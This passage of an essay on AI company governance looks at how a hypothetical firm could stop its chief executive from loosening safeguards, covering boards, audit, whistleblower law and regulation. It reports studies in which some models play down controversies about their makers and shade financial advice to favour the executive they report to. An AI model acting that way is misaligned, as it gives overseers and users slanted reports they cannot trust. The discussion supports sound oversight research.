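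Another objection is that strong outside control could create the danger it is meant to prevent. Officials who can order a company to change its model could order it to favour the government, and the LessWrong post gives the risk from states as much weight as the risk from company leaders. Giving auditors deep access also increases the number of people spies could recruit. These are good reasons to let outsiders inspect and stop a model but not edit it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, divides the powers roughly this way.

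Companies can justify limits on executives without settling how likely a coup is. A chief executive who wants to loosen a classifier to meet a launch date is a far more common problem, and a rule that stops him from doing so on his own also makes it harder for him to tamper with the model for worse reasons.

### Safety officers and boards

Pellworth could appoint a safety officer whose approval the chief executive needs before anyone loosens a safeguard. This won't restrain him if he can dismiss her. Banks have had the same problem with chief risk officers, the executives who watch for reckless lending. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends that a bank remove its chief risk officer only with the board's prior approval, and that it generally announce the removal. Pellworth's board should also set the safety officer's pay and let her speak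 to the directors without the chief executive in the room.

The officer is then only as independent as the board. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. An outside law firm later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct hadn't required them to dismiss him.

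The board explained its decision badly, and a better prepared one might have won. Still, nearly all the staff sided with the company's leader, which casts some doubt on the idea that employees are a check on the person in charge. Meta's directors are in an even weaker position, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes and can replace them.

OpenAI has since given a board committee on safety and security the power to delay a release. The committee can use that power only if it hears about a problem in time. In 2022 the directors learned about India from a chance conversation, so a board needs its own source of information inside the company.

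### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board. Most listed companies and banks have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside checks at AI companies yet covered the governance of the whole organisation. They set out four choices that a company, including Pellworth, would have to make to set up internal audit.

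- Scope. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the governance of the company. The last of these includes who can override a control, so it matters most here. Audits of governance are also the cheapest and go out of date most slowly, but they can miss a rule that works only on paper. Pellworth's auditors should therefore compare the list of exceptions executives have reported with the record of every change to the safety settings, and investigate any change that isn't on the list.
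- Staffing. Employees know the company and don't need to take secrets outside it, but outsiders may think they are marking their own homework. An outside firm looks more independent but sees less, and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Anyone who helped design a control should wait some time before auditing it.
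- Frequency. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, which is reasonable for governance. A quick extra review takes six to eight weeks, and one of the triggers Gomez and colleagues suggest is a release without the required safety approval. Microsoft's test in India would have qualified.
- Information. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intended. Auditors also need interviews, incident records and technical logs to find out what happened. The paper cites Boeing, where audits of 737 MAX production found that staff had not followed documented procedures.

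Gomez and colleagues say little about how to protect auditors from a powerful founder, although they cite earlier work that raises the problem. If the chief executive sets the audit budget or decides what the auditors may read, he can keep them away from his own decisions without openly refusing anything. Pellworth's board would have to approve the budget, the plan and any refusal of access. The paper by Gomez and colleagues also analyzes design options and does not test whether internal audit has prevented harm at an AI company.

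### Outside auditors and whistleblowers

Directors may be the chief executive's friends, so somebody outside the company should check on executives too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine an AI company's safety decisions as well as its models, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out major deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

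For now, an outside auditor can probably catch an executive who overrides a control carelessly, but can't rule out a well-hidden override. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason not to look too hard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

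Employees may know things that auditors miss, but speaking up can cost them money. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI stopped making departing employees' vested shares conditional on such agreements, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

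California has since protected some employees through SB 53, its 2025 law on advanced AI. If staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

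The definition is narrow. A member of Pellworth's safety team would probably qualify if the law covered the company, but Ruth, who works on the product, might not, even if the chief executive gave her the order. Other California laws protect employees who report illegal acts, but they may not apply here, because lowering a threshold may break only the company's own rules.

### Instructions to the model itself

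If a chief executive can replace Ruth with an AI agent, the agent's willingness to refuse becomes one of the limits. AI companies write documents describing how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Anthropic published its document, the constitution for Claude, in January 2026. OpenAI's is the Model Spec.

Anthropic wrote that Claude should by default distrust unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, but it should still not lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down. Anthropic also forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. The reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues. People who seized power illegitimately once needed the help of many others, who could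 refuse, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in the same way.

When people disagree about safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official processes, not to any individual. This helps against an employee who bypasses those processes, but less against a chief executive who controls them. Anthropic also wants Claude to withdraw its help if the official processes engage in extreme misconduct, but loosening a classifier to meet a launch date would hardly count.

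OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source and puts OpenAI's own basic rules above anything a business customer or user writes. A message doesn't gain extra authority by claiming to come from OpenAI, so an employee can't bypass the model's limits by typing that he works there. But the rule doesn't restrain an employee who can change the model's training. The Model Spec doesn't seem to include an equivalent of Anthropic's passage about unauthorised training.

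Written instructions also don't guarantee that an AI system will follow them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. They compare this finding with the companies' stated aims, including Anthropic's statement that it doesn't want Claude "to privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users.

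In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether a model favours its boss. In 5,757 trials, they asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on an investment. Spending less would raise this year's profit, and the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target. The models' standing instructions differed only in two sentences, which stated whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version told the model to be objective.

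Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the company was about to miss the target than when it was on course to reach it. The increase was 3.5 points for models that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. When the investment couldn't affect the bonus, So and Imas found no such effect. In a follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, the increase was 12.2 points if the bonus went to him and 4.2 if it went to a colleague.

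The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The gap between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), and three of the eight models showed no significant increase. The models were also older than the best current ones. Still, if Pellworth uses an agent to review an exception the chief executive wants, it would be sensible to have the agent report to the audit committee, and to test how often its answer changes when the only difference is the chief executive's interest.

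Anyone who can rewrite the instructions can also remove this check. Anthropic says it expects to revise the constitution, but the January text does not state who must approve a revision. The Model Spec doesn't seem to name anyone either. Publishing the documents lets outsiders compare versions, but xAI's experience with Grok's prompts shows that a published copy may differ from the one in use. A company could require its board's safety committee to approve any change to the passages about its own staff, and have an auditor confirm that the published text is the one used in training.

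### The rules in December 2026

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly the same text. Delaney and colleagues explain that both require developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models that only their own staff use. Developers must review their safeguards before using such a model extensively inside the company, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must follow their plan, but neither law sets a minimum standard for it.

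| Rule | Does it reach internal changes and individual access? | Who checks? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | It covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights; the company decides who may change what | The state's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | An office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
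| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | It covers insider threats, security and responsibility for risk, but binds only companies that sign it | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, September 2026 | It covers internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee at each company | None |

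Suppose a large developer's published plan requires two people to approve any loosening of a safeguard, and its chief executive orders an exception. Under SB 53, the company has broken its own plan, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the chief executive could have the plan rewritten so that he alone can approve exceptions. The company would have to publish the new plan and its reasons within 30 days, but the model could already be in use by then. The company would pay any fine, and a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

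Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators how many people can run a model without its safeguards, but neither state law requires this. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and a developer covered by several state laws will probably try to write one plan that satisfies them all.

The EU's rules come closest to addressing this problem. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to protect their models against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves. They must also tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code requires signatories to make somebody responsible for checking whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. If a chief executive overrode a safeguard, people he doesn't command would then be more likely to find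 out. However, the company still chooses who does the checking and can choose its own staff.

A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine for the company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, which is large enough to concern its directors.

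The White House accord covers the right things but has no legal force. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name somebody to oversee it. Each company's own rules will determine whether "internal controls" apply to its chief executive's login, and the accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that ignores its auditor. American consumer protection law might fill a small part of the gap, since it forbids companies to deceive their customers. A company that advertised its outside auditor while secretly overruling it could face a claim.
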